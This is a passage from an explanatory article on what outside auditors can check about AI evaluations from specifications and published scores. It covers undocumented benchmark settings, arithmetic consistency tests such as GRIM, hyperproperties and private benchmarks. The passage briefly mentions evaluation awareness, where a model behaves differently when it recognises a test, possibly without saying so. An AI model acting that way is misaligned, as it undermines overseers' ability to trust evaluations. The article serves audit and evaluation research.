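# Limits of Black-Box Audits: What an Outsider Can Check About an AI Evaluation from Its Specification

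## What is being audited and what the auditor can see

An AI evaluation is a set of tasks for an AI system and a rule for turning the system's answers into a score. Developers publish these scores when they release a model, and customers, regulators and insurers use them to decide how much to rely on the model. An audit of an evaluation is an independent check on whether the score justifies that use. Many auditors work from outside. They have a document describing the evaluation, the score and, if the company running the system permits it, the ability to send the system inputs and read its outputs. Computer scientists call this ability black-box access because the auditor cannot see the system's inner workings.

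This weak position is common. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly accessible products, and that such information rarely includes the precise conditions of an evaluation. Consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation are also only beginning to emerge, according to *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call for comments from NIST, the US standards agency.

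An audit may concern the evaluation's design, the code that implements it, or the AI system under test. The design covers the choice of tasks, the wording of prompts and the scoring rule, and the specification is its written form. The reference implementation is the code that the evaluation's own authors run. The audited system is the model or product being scored, and the provider is the organisation that runs it and answers the auditor's queries.

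An evaluation's code can differ from its design, and a published score may not show it. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and government bodies, defines an evaluation's protocol as its full set of operational procedures, which the code then implements. (The guidance leaves refusal testing out of its scope, but the distinction between protocol and code still applies.) *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to eight cybersecurity benchmarks. For each one, it reconstructs the documented procedure and the procedure in the released code separately, records where the two disagree, and lists the choices that neither source settles. Conformance is agreement between what an implementation does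 and what its specification requires. An evaluation can fail because a bug spoils a good design or because conforming code faithfully carries out a bad one.

The audited system usually includes more than a model. A refusal may come from the model's training, from an instruction that the provider places before every conversation, or from a separate filter that blocks the request before it reaches the model. The auditor sees the refusal but not its source. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that an auditor with black-box access cannot study such filters separately from the rest of the system.

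### A score belongs to a chain of five stages

Berriche and colleagues write the score *S* of a model *m* as a nested function:

*S*(*m*) = *A*(*E*(*I*(*m*, *P*(*D*))))

The steps in the formula run from the inside out. *D* is the dataset, the test items with their reference answers. *P* is the prompt specification, which wraps each item in instructions, examples and formatting. *I* is inference, in which the model produces its outputs under settings for randomness, the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) and the characters that make it stop. *E* is extraction and scoring, in which a grader finds the answer in the output and judges it. The grader may be a set of fixed rules, a test program or another language model. *A* is aggregation, the rule that combines the item scores into one number. The model being evaluated is involved only in *I*, and the evaluators choose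 everything else.

For example, the code for RedSage-Bench, one of the benchmarks in the audit, stopped generation at the first line break. Qwen3.6 begins its output with reasoning, and the first line break came within that reasoning, before any answer, so the grader received empty outputs. When Berriche and colleagues let the same model finish, gave it enough tokens and removed the reasoning before extracting the answer, its score rose by 85.9 percentage points.

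That case is extreme, and it affected one model of ten. Differences between extraction rules affected eight of the ten models, with a maximum effect of 79.7 points and a median of 1.3. So a choice of this kind may barely change most scores but severely distort one or two. The observed failure rates are also specific to cybersecurity benchmarks, as the paper acknowledges. An outsider can't tell from the published scores which ones are distorted.

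An auditor can study changes to the last two stages of the chain by re-scoring, which means applying a new rule to stored outputs. Because the outputs stay fixed, any change in the score comes from the rule. Studying a change to the prompts or the inference settings requires re-generation, which means producing new outputs, and this is possible only if someone is still running the model.

### Levels of access

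The access a provider grants determines what an auditor can check along this chain. The definitions of access levels below follow Casper and colleagues and Brundage and colleagues, with a lowest level added for an auditor who has only documents.

| Level of access | What the auditor has |
|---|---|
| Specification only | The document and the reported scores, with no means of querying the system |
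| Specification with black-box access | The same, plus the ability to send inputs and see outputs |
| Partial internal access | Some view of the workings, such as the probabilities behind each output token |
| Full internal access | The model's weights, activations and gradients, and the ability to train it further |
| Access to records of development | Training data, source code, logs, internal documents and internal evaluation results |

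The first four rows build on one another. Records of development are separate, since a company can hand over its logs without giving access to the weights, or the reverse. This matters a good deal when auditing an evaluation, because the records include the reference implementation, the scoring rubric and the stored outputs of the original run. An auditor with all the model's weights might still not know which code produced the published number.

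The literature uses these labels less consistently than the table does. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count access to a model's raw written reasoning, and to versions of the model without harmlessness training, as black-box access. Brundage and colleagues place the first under grey-box access, their term for a partial view of the workings, and the second among the additional resources outside the model. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" for the position of a company that deploys another firm's model and holds the logs but none of the internals. In the strict sense, "black-box access" means access to inputs and outputs only, but because usage varies, readers learn little from an audit report that gives only that label.

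A ladder of access levels doesn't capture every dimension of access. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to the model, information about it, and time. They note that external evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Casper and colleagues hold that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, defend it as the necessary minimum.

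### An invented example

Suppose that a developer publishes an evaluation of a new model. The model refused 97.0% of 400 harmful requests (388 of 400), and the developer concludes that it is safe to release. The case is invented, but the form of the statement is ordinary. It reads as a single claim, and at least eight claims are packed into it:

1. The number is arithmetically possible. Some whole number of refusals, counted over the stated items by the stated rule, gives 97.0%.
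2. The specification is complete. A competent team could run the same evaluation from the document without having to guess.
3. The code conforms. What the developer ran is what the specification describes.
4. The run used the named model, in the version and configuration that the developer means to release.
5. The grader is right. The 388 outputs that it counted as refusals were refusals, and the other 12 were not.
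6. The sample supports a general rate. The 400 requests stand in for the much larger set of harmful requests that people might send.
7. Behaviour is the same outside the test.
8. Refusal on these items means safety.

Several of these details matter even though they look like formalities. One is the name of the model. Brundage and colleagues list among evaluators' practical problems that some providers substitute weaker or compressed versions of a model without notice when their servers are overloaded. A report can therefore name the correct model even if the version being served changed from hour to hour.

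The general rate is a different quantity from the rate on 400 particular items. A separate NIST publication on the statistics of benchmarks uses the term "generalized accuracy" for the quantity it estimates from benchmark results with an explicit statistical model. A count of 388 does not come with such a model, so estimating the general rate from it requires an assumption about where the 400 requests came from.

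Claims about behaviour outside the test face the problem of evaluation awareness, which means that a system's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that this can happen, and that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The last claim on the list concerns construct validity, the degree to which a score measures what people say it measures. A model could refuse all 400 requests and still be dangerous in ways that none of them test.

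The eight claims bear on the conclusion in different ways. If the grader mistook evasive but helpful answers for refusals, the true number of refusals is lower and the case for release is weaker. If the specification is incomplete, the count may still be accurate, but outsiders cannot reproduce it. An error in any of the claims, such as a misprinted percentage, takes away support for "safe to release" but does not show that the model is unsafe.

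### Refuting and establishing

If the invented developer had made the stronger claim that "the model refuses every harmful request", a single harmful answer would refute it. The 12 outputs that were not refusals would therefore be enough, provided that the grader judged them correctly and they came from the named model. No number of refusals could prove the claim, because a language model has far too many possible inputs to try them all, and the next request might succeed.

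The same asymmetry applies to searches for the worst case. Brundage and colleagues describe the most harmful output that testers manage to obtain as only a lower bound on the worst the system could do. Sampling theory addresses how much testers can infer about the frequency of failure from a long run of passes.

One success is enough to establish a claim about what a model *can* do, such as "This model can write a working exploit for this flaw." No series of failures refutes the claim, since a better prompt might have worked. A developer who reports that a model lacks some dangerous ability is therefore claiming that no possible attempt would succeed, based on the attempts that someone made.

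Most published results are rates, which fit neither pattern neatly. Cen and Alur treat an audit of such a claim as a hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, the null hypothesis, and gives it up only if the evidence against it is strong enough. If the auditor presumes that the system complies, strong evidence can overturn that presumption, but weak evidence against it does not confirm compliance. Their example is New York City's Local Law 144, under which employers must obtain a bias audit of automated hiring tools before using them. The city's rules call for enough data to make the audit "statistically significant" but do not name the null hypothesis. If the auditor presumes that the tool is fair, and it is, no amount of data will produce the kind of significance the rules seem to require.

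An auditor can reverse the test. In the invented example, the auditor would presume that the true refusal rate is below some required level and ask whether 388 refusals in 400 requests are enough to reject that presumption. This moves the burden of proof to the developer, who then has a reason to disclose more. Both versions of the test depend on assumptions about how the requests were drawn. Either way, the auditor reaches a conclusion with a stated risk of error, which is weaker than proof but often the most that a rate claim allows.

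### Claims about one run and claims about many

For some requirements, no single output can prove a violation, however bad the system is. Clarkson and Schneider (2009) explain why in *Hyperproperties*, a paper on computer security. They describe a system by its traces, where a trace is the sequence of states in one execution. Some requirements can be checked on each trace separately. For example, a program may be required never to write to the network after reading a file. This requirement is a safety property, a technical term unrelated to AI safety. It forbids something bad that an observer can detect in finite time and that no later event can undo, so one recorded run is enough to prove a violation. "The model never reveals this password" is a requirement of the same kind.

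Other requirements concern the whole set of runs that a system can produce, and Clarkson and Schneider call these hyperproperties. Equal treatment is the example that matters most for AI audits. Suppose a model should answer two medical questions alike when they differ only in the patient's nationality, but it gives one patient a full answer and tells the other to see a doctor. Each reply is acceptable alone, and the fault appears only when someone compares them. Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement a 2-safety hyperproperty if two runs are enough to refute it. Cen and Alur give a fairness criterion with this structure, in which the difference between two outputs may not exceed a fixed multiple of the difference between the two inputs. An auditor who draws requests at random and grades the replies one at a time will never test this criterion, because testing it requires deliberately building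 matched pairs.

Language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions, even with the randomness setting at zero. Two differing replies refute the claim that matched inputs always get identical answers, but not the claim that matched inputs have the same *chance* of a full answer. To test the second claim, the auditor has to repeat both questions many times and compare how often each gets a full answer, which again requires statistics.

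Catching a violation can take many more than two runs. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that holds a secret split into *k* shares and must never output all of them across its executions. An observer may need *k* runs to catch the violation. People misuse AI in a similar way when they break a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces and spread them over several accounts. Brundage and colleagues say researchers demonstrated this tactic before it appeared in real use. An evaluation that grades 400 requests one by one, as in the invented example, cannot detect it.

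Claims about averages are even harder to refute. Clarkson and Schneider show that no finite set of observations strictly refutes a requirement on mean response time over all executions, because enough quick responses later could always bring the mean back down. The same reasoning applies to a claimed refusal rate of 97% over all the harmful requests a model will ever receive. A bad sample can make the figure very hard to believe, but it cannot contradict it in the way that one leaked password contradicts "never". Clarkson and Schneider also observe that a limit on the *maximum* response time in each execution would be an ordinary safety property, which a single run could refute. Developers have a similar choice when they word their claims. A single counterexample would refute "The model never gives synthesis instructions for the agents on this list", but not a claim about an overall percentage.

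An auditor with black-box access is in much the same position as the observer in Clarkson and Schneider's theory, who watches a system from outside, may reset it at any time, and ends up with a finite collection of partial runs. Clarkson and Schneider assume that every run comes from the same system. An auditor who queries a commercial service has to check this, because the provider may update the model between the two halves of a matched pair.

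### The order of work

The eight claims suggest doing the checks that need the least access first, and doing each check before those that rely on it. An auditor first looks for what the specification leaves open, then tests whether the reported numbers are arithmetically possible. Neither step requires any queries. Next, people or models that have not seen the original code rebuild the evaluation from the specification. If the rebuild's scores differ from the published ones, the auditor has to find the stage of the chain responsible. The auditor then tests the grader separately, on answers whose quality is already known, and after that examines whether refusals on these items measure safety at all.

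The auditor queries the system after checking the rule that scores its answers, because the results mean little until the auditor trusts that rule. At this stage, the auditor also considers whether the system or its provider behaves differently when someone is checking. To check the claim that the original run used the named model, the auditor relies on whatever evidence the provider recorded at the time, since the run is a past event. The last steps are to examine the system's internals, if the provider grants access, and to word the audit's opinion.

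## Finding what the specification leaves out

An auditor can check whether a specification is complete by reading it, without code or queries. It is incomplete if two competent programmers, working from the document alone, could make different choices that change the score. *IdeaAmbig* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same test to descriptions of research methods. A description fails if two implementers could build materially different methods and nothing in it shows which one was meant. *IdeaAmbig* lets descriptions leave routine numerical settings open, but an evaluation specification needs to state them, because even the maximum length of a reply can determine whether an answer reaches the grader.

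### The nine settings

Berriche and colleagues divide everything that happens after the choice of test items into nine settings.

| Setting | What the document has to fix |
|---|---|
| Prompt template | The exact words around each item, with any system instruction and worked examples |
| Chat formatting | Whether those words go in as plain text or inside the model's own conversation markers |
| Decoding | How the model picks each next token, including the degree of randomness |
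| Maximum output length | How many tokens the model may produce |
| Stop sequences | Any characters that end the output early |
| Answer extraction | Which part of the output counts as the answer |
| Scoring rule | When an answer earns credit, and whether partial credit exists |
| Denominator | Which items enter the total, including those with empty or unreadable replies |
| Aggregation | How results on single items or tasks become the reported number |

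The auditor fills in the list once per task, since tasks within one benchmark often run under different settings. For each setting, the auditor copies out any passage that covers it and marks the setting as specified, undefined or contradicted. A setting is specified if the passage allows only one reading, undefined if no passage covers it or the passage is as vague as "we used standard parameters", and contradicted if two sources give different values.

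An auditor can find omissions by reading the specification alone, and a careful one can also catch places where it contradicts itself. Finding a conflict between the specification and the code requires both, so an auditor without the code should treat every item marked "specified" as provisional.

The nine settings also don't identify the test items, so an outsider could copy every setting and still run a different test. The auditor therefore has to record separately which items the score covers. For example, the paper on SecBench, a cybersecurity benchmark, describes 47,910 questions, but the public release contains only 3,000, of which 661 are multiple-choice questions in English.

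A language model asked to find what a specification leaves out will probably miss most of the gaps. Ma and colleagues gave 13 models descriptions containing 163 real gaps, collected from reproducibility reports and programmers' posted questions about published code. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 9.6% of the gaps on their main measure, which also required it to put each gap in the right category. Without that requirement, its plain accuracy rose from 16.0% to 40.5%. When shown the gap, it asked a suitable clarifying question 80.6% of the time. The difference between finding a gap and asking about one suggests that nine narrow questions would work better than "is anything missing?", though Ma and colleagues did not test such a checklist.

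### Eight benchmarks, 72 pairs

In September 2026, Berriche and colleagues published the results of this check on eight cybersecurity benchmarks, covering 72 pairs of benchmark and setting. The documentation matched the released code for 28 pairs. Another 36 pairs were undefined and 8 were contradicted, so the documentation alone was not enough to reproduce 44 of the 72 (61%).

The gaps are unevenly spread. MMLU-CS, the computer-security part of a widely used multiple-choice test, had one gap out of a possible nine, while RedSage-Bench and SecBench each had eight. Six of the eight benchmarks had a matched scoring rule, but only MMLU-CS had a matched denominator, and none documented its stop sequences. This is probably because authors write down the decisions they remember making and leave out settings that a software library supplies by default.

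Some of the 36 omissions may be harmless. Authors who used no stop sequence might see no reason to mention it. But a reader can't distinguish "none" from "not mentioned", and the line-break rule that left Qwen3.6 with empty answers on RedSage-Bench was a setting of exactly this kind. (How far each setting moves a score is a question for the comparison of rebuilt and original results.)

Only three of the eight contradictions are clear cases where the documentation describes one thing and the code does another. Three others, all in RedSage-Bench, are conflicts between two released code examples. Another concerns SECURE, whose paper gives a temperature of 0.7, but no code for running the models was released, so the paper has no code to contradict. The last, in AthenaBench, is closer to an omission. Berriche and colleagues also count the scoring rules of SECURE and SecBench as matched, although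 their own detailed record lists no released scorer for either. These problems don't change the total of 44 gaps, which includes both omissions and contradictions, but they mean that fewer than 28 settings have been compared with running code.

### Two contradictions in detail

CyberMetric is a set of multiple-choice questions on cybersecurity. The paper, *CyberMetric* (Tihanyi, Ferrag and colleagues, 2024), gives the decoding settings as temperature 1.0, top-p 0.9 and top-k 50. With these settings, the model draws each token at random according to its own probabilities, but only from the 50 most likely tokens, and within those only from the smallest group that holds 90% of the probability. The released script passes none of these values to the model, so the server's defaults apply. Berriche and colleagues treat the result as greedy decoding, in which the model always takes the most likely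 token. The same script would decode differently on a server with other defaults.

Tihanyi and colleagues note that a model's score may vary by 3 to 4 percentage points from one run to the next. Variation of that size fits random sampling better than greedy decoding, so the published scores may well have come from the settings in the paper rather than the script as released, though only the original logs could settle which were used.

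The text also has a gap. Tihanyi and colleagues write that they tested all 25 models on one Amazon server, which can't be literally true of GPT-4o, because OpenAI runs that model on its own infrastructure and has not released its weights. A reader who notices this would mark decoding for the hosted models as undefined without opening the code.

CyberMetric's prompt has the same problem, since its wording in the project's README differs from its wording in the script. Inspect Evals' *CyberMetric*, a public reimplementation, also words its instructions differently from the script and leaves the temperature for the user to set. Three people could therefore run three different tests and each report the result in good faith as a CyberMetric score.

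The AthenaBench case turns on a single number. One of its tasks asks the model to rate the severity of software flaws on CVSS, a standard scale that runs from 0 to 10. The benchmark converts the model's average error into a percentage:

score = 100 × max(0, 1 − MAD / *R*)

MAD is the mean absolute deviation, the average distance between the model's ratings and the reference ratings. *R* is a constant, the average error at which the score reaches zero. Berriche and colleagues found its value, 7.7, in a configuration file and nowhere in the paper. Someone with only the paper could notice that the value was missing but would need the file to learn what it was. With *R* = 7.7, a model whose average error is 1.54 points scores 80.0%. A programmer who had only the paper might reasonably choose 10, the full width of the scale, and the same answers would then score 84.6%.

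### Why agent evaluations need more fields

The nine settings suit a test in which the model receives one input and returns one output. In an agent evaluation, the model works through a task with many steps, such as repairing a program or booking something on a website, and the result of each step becomes part of the next input. A small early difference can therefore change everything the model sees afterwards.

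The specification also needs to state the scaffold, the tools, the stopping rule and the environment image. The scaffold is the program that runs the model in a loop, carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The tools are the commands available to the model. The stopping rule limits steps, tokens or time, and a limit of 30 steps fails any model that needs 31. The environment image is a packaged copy of the computer the model works on, with its files and installed software.

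*What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) began with two reports whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still could not decide which score to cite. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the maintainers of the official scaffold had changed what its version tag pointed to in the meantime.

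A tag is a weak identifier because the publisher of an environment image can attach the same tag to new contents. Someone who follows the original instructions a year later may download a different image without knowing it. A content digest is computed from the image's contents, so any change to the image produces a different digest. A build recipe is not enough to identify an image. The developers of MLE-bench, a test of machine-learning engineering, published theirs, but Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out that the resulting image varies from one build to the next. The name of a commercial model, like a tag, is a weak identifier. For these models, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for the date of the run, which lets a reader check the provider's list of changes, if the provider keeps one.

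Their audit, published in May 2026, covers eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks and four that introduced older, static ones. It scores each paper and its public code repository on five fields: benchmark identity, scaffold and environment, inference settings, cost, and breakdown of failures. Static benchmarks have no scaffold, so their papers are scored on four. Each field scores 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none, and the paper's score is the unweighted average. The agent papers averaged 0.38 and the static ones 0.66. No agent paper gave a digest for its environment image, and all eight scored 0 for cost.

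The scaffold field, which only the agent papers have, raises the agent average in Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scores, though they suggest it pulls the average down. The agent papers averaged 0.44 on that field and 0.38 overall, and leaving it out would lower their average to 0.36. They scored lower than the static papers overall because of identity, cost and failure breakdown, but did slightly better on inference settings.

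One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and the scores are inconsistent in places. The written rule for inference settings requires the sampling method and the number of attempts per task. The papers on SWE-bench and AgentBench both give these, and both omit the software that ran their open models, yet AgentBench got 1 and SWE-bench got 0.5. Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second rater might change two or three scores. Moving one agent score by half a point shifts the agent average by little more than 0.01, so two or three such changes would not close a gap of 0.28. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call their work a pilot, and twelve well-known papers are too few to describe the field. The scores also measure only disclosure, so a paper could get full marks for a badly designed experiment.

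### When the items are private

Some developers withhold their test items because models may train on questions posted online and then score well from memory. *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) cites a report that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten older programming-contest problems and none of ten recent ones. Testing a commercial model also exposes the questions, because the provider can log every query sent to its servers.

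One proposal is to keep a benchmark's content private and make its design public. The content is the questions, the answer key, the rule for matching outputs to the key and the method of aggregation. The design is what the benchmark is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The proposal is modeled on the SAT, the American university admission test, whose owner keeps the live questions private but publishes the test's specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

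Where that line is drawn matters a great deal to an auditor, because if the matching rule and the aggregation are private, the scoring half of the nine-setting list can't be filled in. Truong and colleagues want to hide aggregation because the public ranking formula of Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous models, gave developers something to optimise for. But they are inconsistent, since elsewhere in the same paper they list scoring criteria and scoring methods among the things a public design should disclose. The second position is much better for auditing, and a developer can usually publish all nine settings, with a few retired items as samples, without revealing any live questions.

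Even then, an outsider cannot see whether the items match their description, whether many of them are near-duplicates, or whether the key is right. One RedSage-Bench question asks for the total length of a packet with a 20-byte header and 32 bytes of data, and the key gives 60 instead of 52. Berriche and colleagues could catch that error because they could read the question. A published commitment can prevent anyone from swapping the hidden file unnoticed, but it does not correct errors already in the file.

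When test items are private, the job of checking them therefore falls to whoever can see them. For the SAT, outside specialists monitor how individual questions perform. NIST, which keeps its face-recognition test data secret, has no commercial stake in the results. Scale AI runs a private leaderboard called SEAL but also supplies training data to model developers, which Truong and colleagues see as a conflict of interest. They acknowledge that some critics would publish everything and keep adding new questions, while others would hide the scoring rubrics too. Results are hardest to trust when a developer tests its own model on its own private items and no outsider reads them.

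### The check on the invented example

Suppose the invented developer's document contains nothing about method except one sentence reporting 388 refusals in 400 requests. The list then looks like this.

| Setting | Mark | What the auditor would ask or note |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt template | Undefined | Did a system instruction tell the model to refuse? |
| Chat formatting | Undefined | Did each request arrive as an ordinary user message? |
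| Decoding | Undefined | What temperature, and how many attempts per request? |
| Maximum output length | Undefined | Could the limit cut a reply off after its opening apology? |
| Stop sequences | Undefined | Did any characters end replies early? |
| Answer extraction | Undefined | Did the grader read the whole reply or only the start? |
| Scoring rule | Undefined | Do evasive, partial or empty replies count as refusals? |
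| Denominator | Specified | All 400 requests count |
| Aggregation | Specified | Refusals divided by requests |

The document leaves seven of the nine settings undefined. The mark for aggregation assumes one attempt per request. If the developer made five attempts and took a majority, the document would have to state the majority rule too. No setting is contradicted, but only because the developer has released no code to compare with the document.

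Several of the missing settings could inflate the refusal count. If ten of the 388 "refusals" were empty replies caused by a server fault, the model declined only 378 requests, or 94.5%. A tight length limit could also inflate the count by cutting off replies that begin with an apology before they go on to help. The auditor has no evidence that either happened, but can't rule them out from the document. The developer could answer all seven questions in half a page, which would make the specification complete enough to rebuild the evaluation. The auditor would still have only the developer's word that the original run followed those answers.

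## Testing whether the reported scores are arithmetically possible

A test with a fixed number of items can produce only certain scores, so an auditor can check whether a reported score is possible from the score and the specification alone. In the invented example, each of the 400 requests is worth 0.25 percentage points, so the refusal rate can be 96.75% or 97.0% but nothing in between. A reported rate of 97.0% is possible because it equals 388 refusals. A rate of 96.9% is not, because it would take between 387.4 and 387.8 refusals, and no whole number falls in that range.

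Whether a score is possible depends on the scoring rule as well as the number of items. If the grader gave half a point for a partial refusal, the test would have 800 half-points, and 775 of them would make 96.875%, which rounds to 96.9%. An auditor who calls a score impossible is therefore assuming a scoring rule that the invented developer's document doesn't state.

Averaging over several runs also changes which scores are possible. On a 198-item test, 158 correct answers give 79.8% and 159 give 80.3%, so a single run cannot score 80.0%. Five runs can average exactly 80%, with 792 correct answers out of 990. Three runs can average 80.0% after rounding (475 out of 594), but two or four cannot. An auditor could therefore refute "80.0%, averaged over four runs" without querying the model, but could not refute "80.0%" if the developer doesn't say how many runs there were.

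### The GRIM test

The idea comes from psychology, where Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, checked whether published averages of whole-number answers, such as ratings from 1 to 7, were possible. GRIM stands for "granularity-related inconsistency of means", and granularity is the gap between neighbouring possible values. In one of their made-up examples, 52 people give an average rating of 6.28. Multiplying 6.28 by 52 gives 326.56, but whole-number ratings must add up to a whole number, and the nearest are 326 and 327. Dividing these by 52 gives averages that round to 6.27 and 6.29, so 52 such ratings cannot average 6.28.

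Percentages work the same way, with each "yes" counted as 1 and each "no" as 0. A percentage with one decimal place is a proportion with three decimal places, so the test can catch errors in samples of fewer than 1,000. Brown and Heathers give the example of 29.1% of 847 people, which is impossible because 246 people make 29.0% and 247 make 29.2%.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent articles from three leading psychology journals and found 71 that they could test. Of these, 36 contained at least one impossible value, and 16 had problems they rated as substantial. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received data or technical details for nine, and all nine contained reporting errors. Many of the errors had mundane causes, such as misreported sample sizes, missing answers and a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells. Brown and Heathers do not rule out manipulation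 in other articles, and authors willing to share their data may not be typical.

GRIM also produces false alarms when the auditor has the wrong denominator. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a dispute over whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each participant's score as one rating, so several averages looked impossible. The original researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which made some of those averages possible. An auditor who overlooks partial credit in an AI evaluation would make the same mistake.

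Exact ties also need care. If 40 patients have a total score of 227, their average is exactly 5.675. The 2026 commentary treats a reported 5.67 as a failure because standard rounding gives 5.68. Brown and Heathers accept either value, since some software rounds ties to the nearest even digit. With 400 items and one decimal place, every odd count is a tie. For example, 385 refusals make 96.25%, which may appear as 96.2% or 96.3%. Before calling a score impossible, an auditor should use the lenient rule, which accepts either rounding. A reported 96.9% fails even under that rule.

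### Several scores at once

Developers often report several scores from the same items, and these scores constrain one another. *Testing the consistency of performance scores reported for binary classification problems* (Fazekas and Kovács, 2024) presents a test based on these constraints for systems that sort items into two classes, positive and negative. In a refusal evaluation, the positives could be harmful requests that the model should refuse, and the negatives harmless requests that it should answer.

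The auditor knows the number of positives, *p*, and the number of negatives, *n*. The unknowns are the true positives, *tp* (harmful requests refused), and the true negatives, *tn* (harmless requests answered). Three common scores depend on them:

- accuracy = (*tp* + *tn*) / (*p* + *n*)
- sensitivity = *tp* / *p*
- specificity = *tn* / *n*

Each printed score stands for an interval. A score of 0.945 means a true value between 0.9445 and 0.9455 if the authors rounded it to the nearest digit, or between 0.944 and 0.946 if they may have cut off digits or always rounded up. The check searches for whole numbers of true positives (*tp*) and true negatives (*tn*) that put every score inside its interval. If no such pair exists, the scores cannot have come from the evaluation as described. For large test sets, a faster version goes through the possible values of one count and calculates which values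 of the other each score allows. This version covers 20 kinds of score.

The two researchers released the method as a Python package, mlscorecheck. The introductory example in the package's *ML score check* has 100 positives and 200 negatives and allows an error of 0.0001 in each score.

| Reported score | Correct answers required | Whole number in range |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy 0.9567 | 286.98 to 287.04 of 300 | 287 |
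| Sensitivity 0.8545 | 85.44 to 85.46 of 100 | None |
| Specificity 0.9734 | 194.66 to 194.70 of 200 | None |

The reported sensitivity and specificity are each impossible because they would require 85.45 and 194.68 correct answers, and these counts must be whole numbers. Even if fractions were allowed, the three scores would be inconsistent. The two counts add up to about 280 correct answers, an accuracy of 0.9338, but the reported accuracy requires 287.

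Scores can also be inconsistent with one another even when each is possible on its own. Suppose the report gave a sensitivity of 0.8500, a specificity of 0.9750 and an accuracy of 0.9367 for 100 positive and 200 negative cases. These correspond to 85, 195 and 281 correct answers, all whole numbers, so each score would pass GRIM. But the three scores can't all be right, because 85 and 195 correct answers add up to 280, not 281.

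In a larger example with 1,000 positives and 6,000 negatives, Fazekas and Kovács report that three scores rule out all but two of about six million possible pairs of true positive and true negative counts. The remaining pairs have 743 true positives and either 4,031 or 4,032 true negatives. However, both pairs give an accuracy of about 0.682, while the paper prints 0.6801, so the printed scores fail the paper's own test. The printed accuracy is almost certainly a misprint for 0.6821, which yields exactly the two published pairs.

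### How averaging changes the test

Many medical studies use cross-validation. Researchers divide their data into, say, five parts, called folds, train a system on four and test it on the fifth, then repeat this until they have tested on each fold once. They can then calculate each score from the combined counts of all five folds, or calculate it for each fold and average the results.

If the counts are added up across folds before the scores are computed, the same test applies to the totals. If the scores are averaged across folds, the test is much harder, because every fold has its own unknown *tp* and *tn*. Even five folds with about ten positives and ten negatives each allow roughly ten billion combinations. Fazekas and Kovács therefore use integer linear programming, a standard method for deciding whether any whole numbers satisfy a set of linear conditions. It works for accuracy, sensitivity,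 specificity and the average of the last two, but not for scores such as F1, whose formula is not linear in the counts.

If a paper doesn't say how many positives each fold contained, the auditor has to test every way of dividing the positives among the folds, and the scores are impossible only if no division could produce them. If the paper doesn't say whether the authors averaged scores across folds or added up counts, the auditor has to test both methods.

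Language-model evaluations rarely use folds, but they often average over tasks or categories, which raises the same problem. Suppose the invented developer's model refused 340 of 350 requests in English and 48 of 50 in other languages. The overall rate for the 400 requests is still 97.0%, but the average of the two category rates is 96.6%. An auditor who assumed the score was the share of all 400 requests refused would wrongly call 96.6% impossible.

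### Results in medical research

Fazekas and Kovács had already applied an earlier form of the test to the 100 most cited papers on finding blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The useful part of each photograph is a disc, and about 30% of the pixels lie outside it. These pixels are easy to classify as containing no vessels, so counting them raises accuracy and specificity. Most of the papers didn't specify whether their scores included these pixels.

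The two choices give different numbers of negatives, so the test could often tell which one a paper had used. About 30% of the papers had scores that fitted neither choice. Each of the others fitted one, and papers that counted every pixel reported higher scores. Researchers had been ranking the two groups together as if their scores were comparable. The test can therefore sometimes identify an undisclosed denominator as well as expose an error.

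Of ten highly cited skin-lesion papers, seven gave enough detail to test, and they contained 139 sets of scores. Thirty sets failed, 24 of them from two papers. In one, all 20 sets failed, and some reported an accuracy higher than both sensitivity and specificity. This is impossible because accuracy is a weighted average of the two, and a reader can spot it without software. The other paper had used an unusual weighting, which explained its four failures. Fazekas and Kovács thought the scattered failures in three other papers were probably caused by typing errors.

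Their third case concerns predicting premature birth from electrical signals of the uterus. The dataset has 38 positives and 262 negatives, and one paper reported an accuracy of 0.9447, a sensitivity of 0.9139 and a specificity of 0.9733, averaged over five folds. There are 918 ways to divide the data into five folds, and none of them could produce these scores.

The paper also used artificial copies of the rare positive cases, which brought the positives to 244. If the copies were in the test folds as well as the training data, the system was tested on near-duplicates of cases it had learned from. With 244 positives, Fazekas and Kovács found a division into folds that produces the reported scores. They call this numerical confirmation of an earlier study, which had rebuilt 11 such systems by hand and attributed the reported scores to the copies. The confirmation is weaker than it sounds,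 because the division they print has one fold with a single positive among 102 cases and another with 100 positives among 101, which random division would almost never produce. Other divisions may fit too, but the arithmetic proves only that the scores did not come from the original 300 cases. The evidence that the copies explain the scores still comes mainly from the rebuilt systems.

### What a failure and a pass mean

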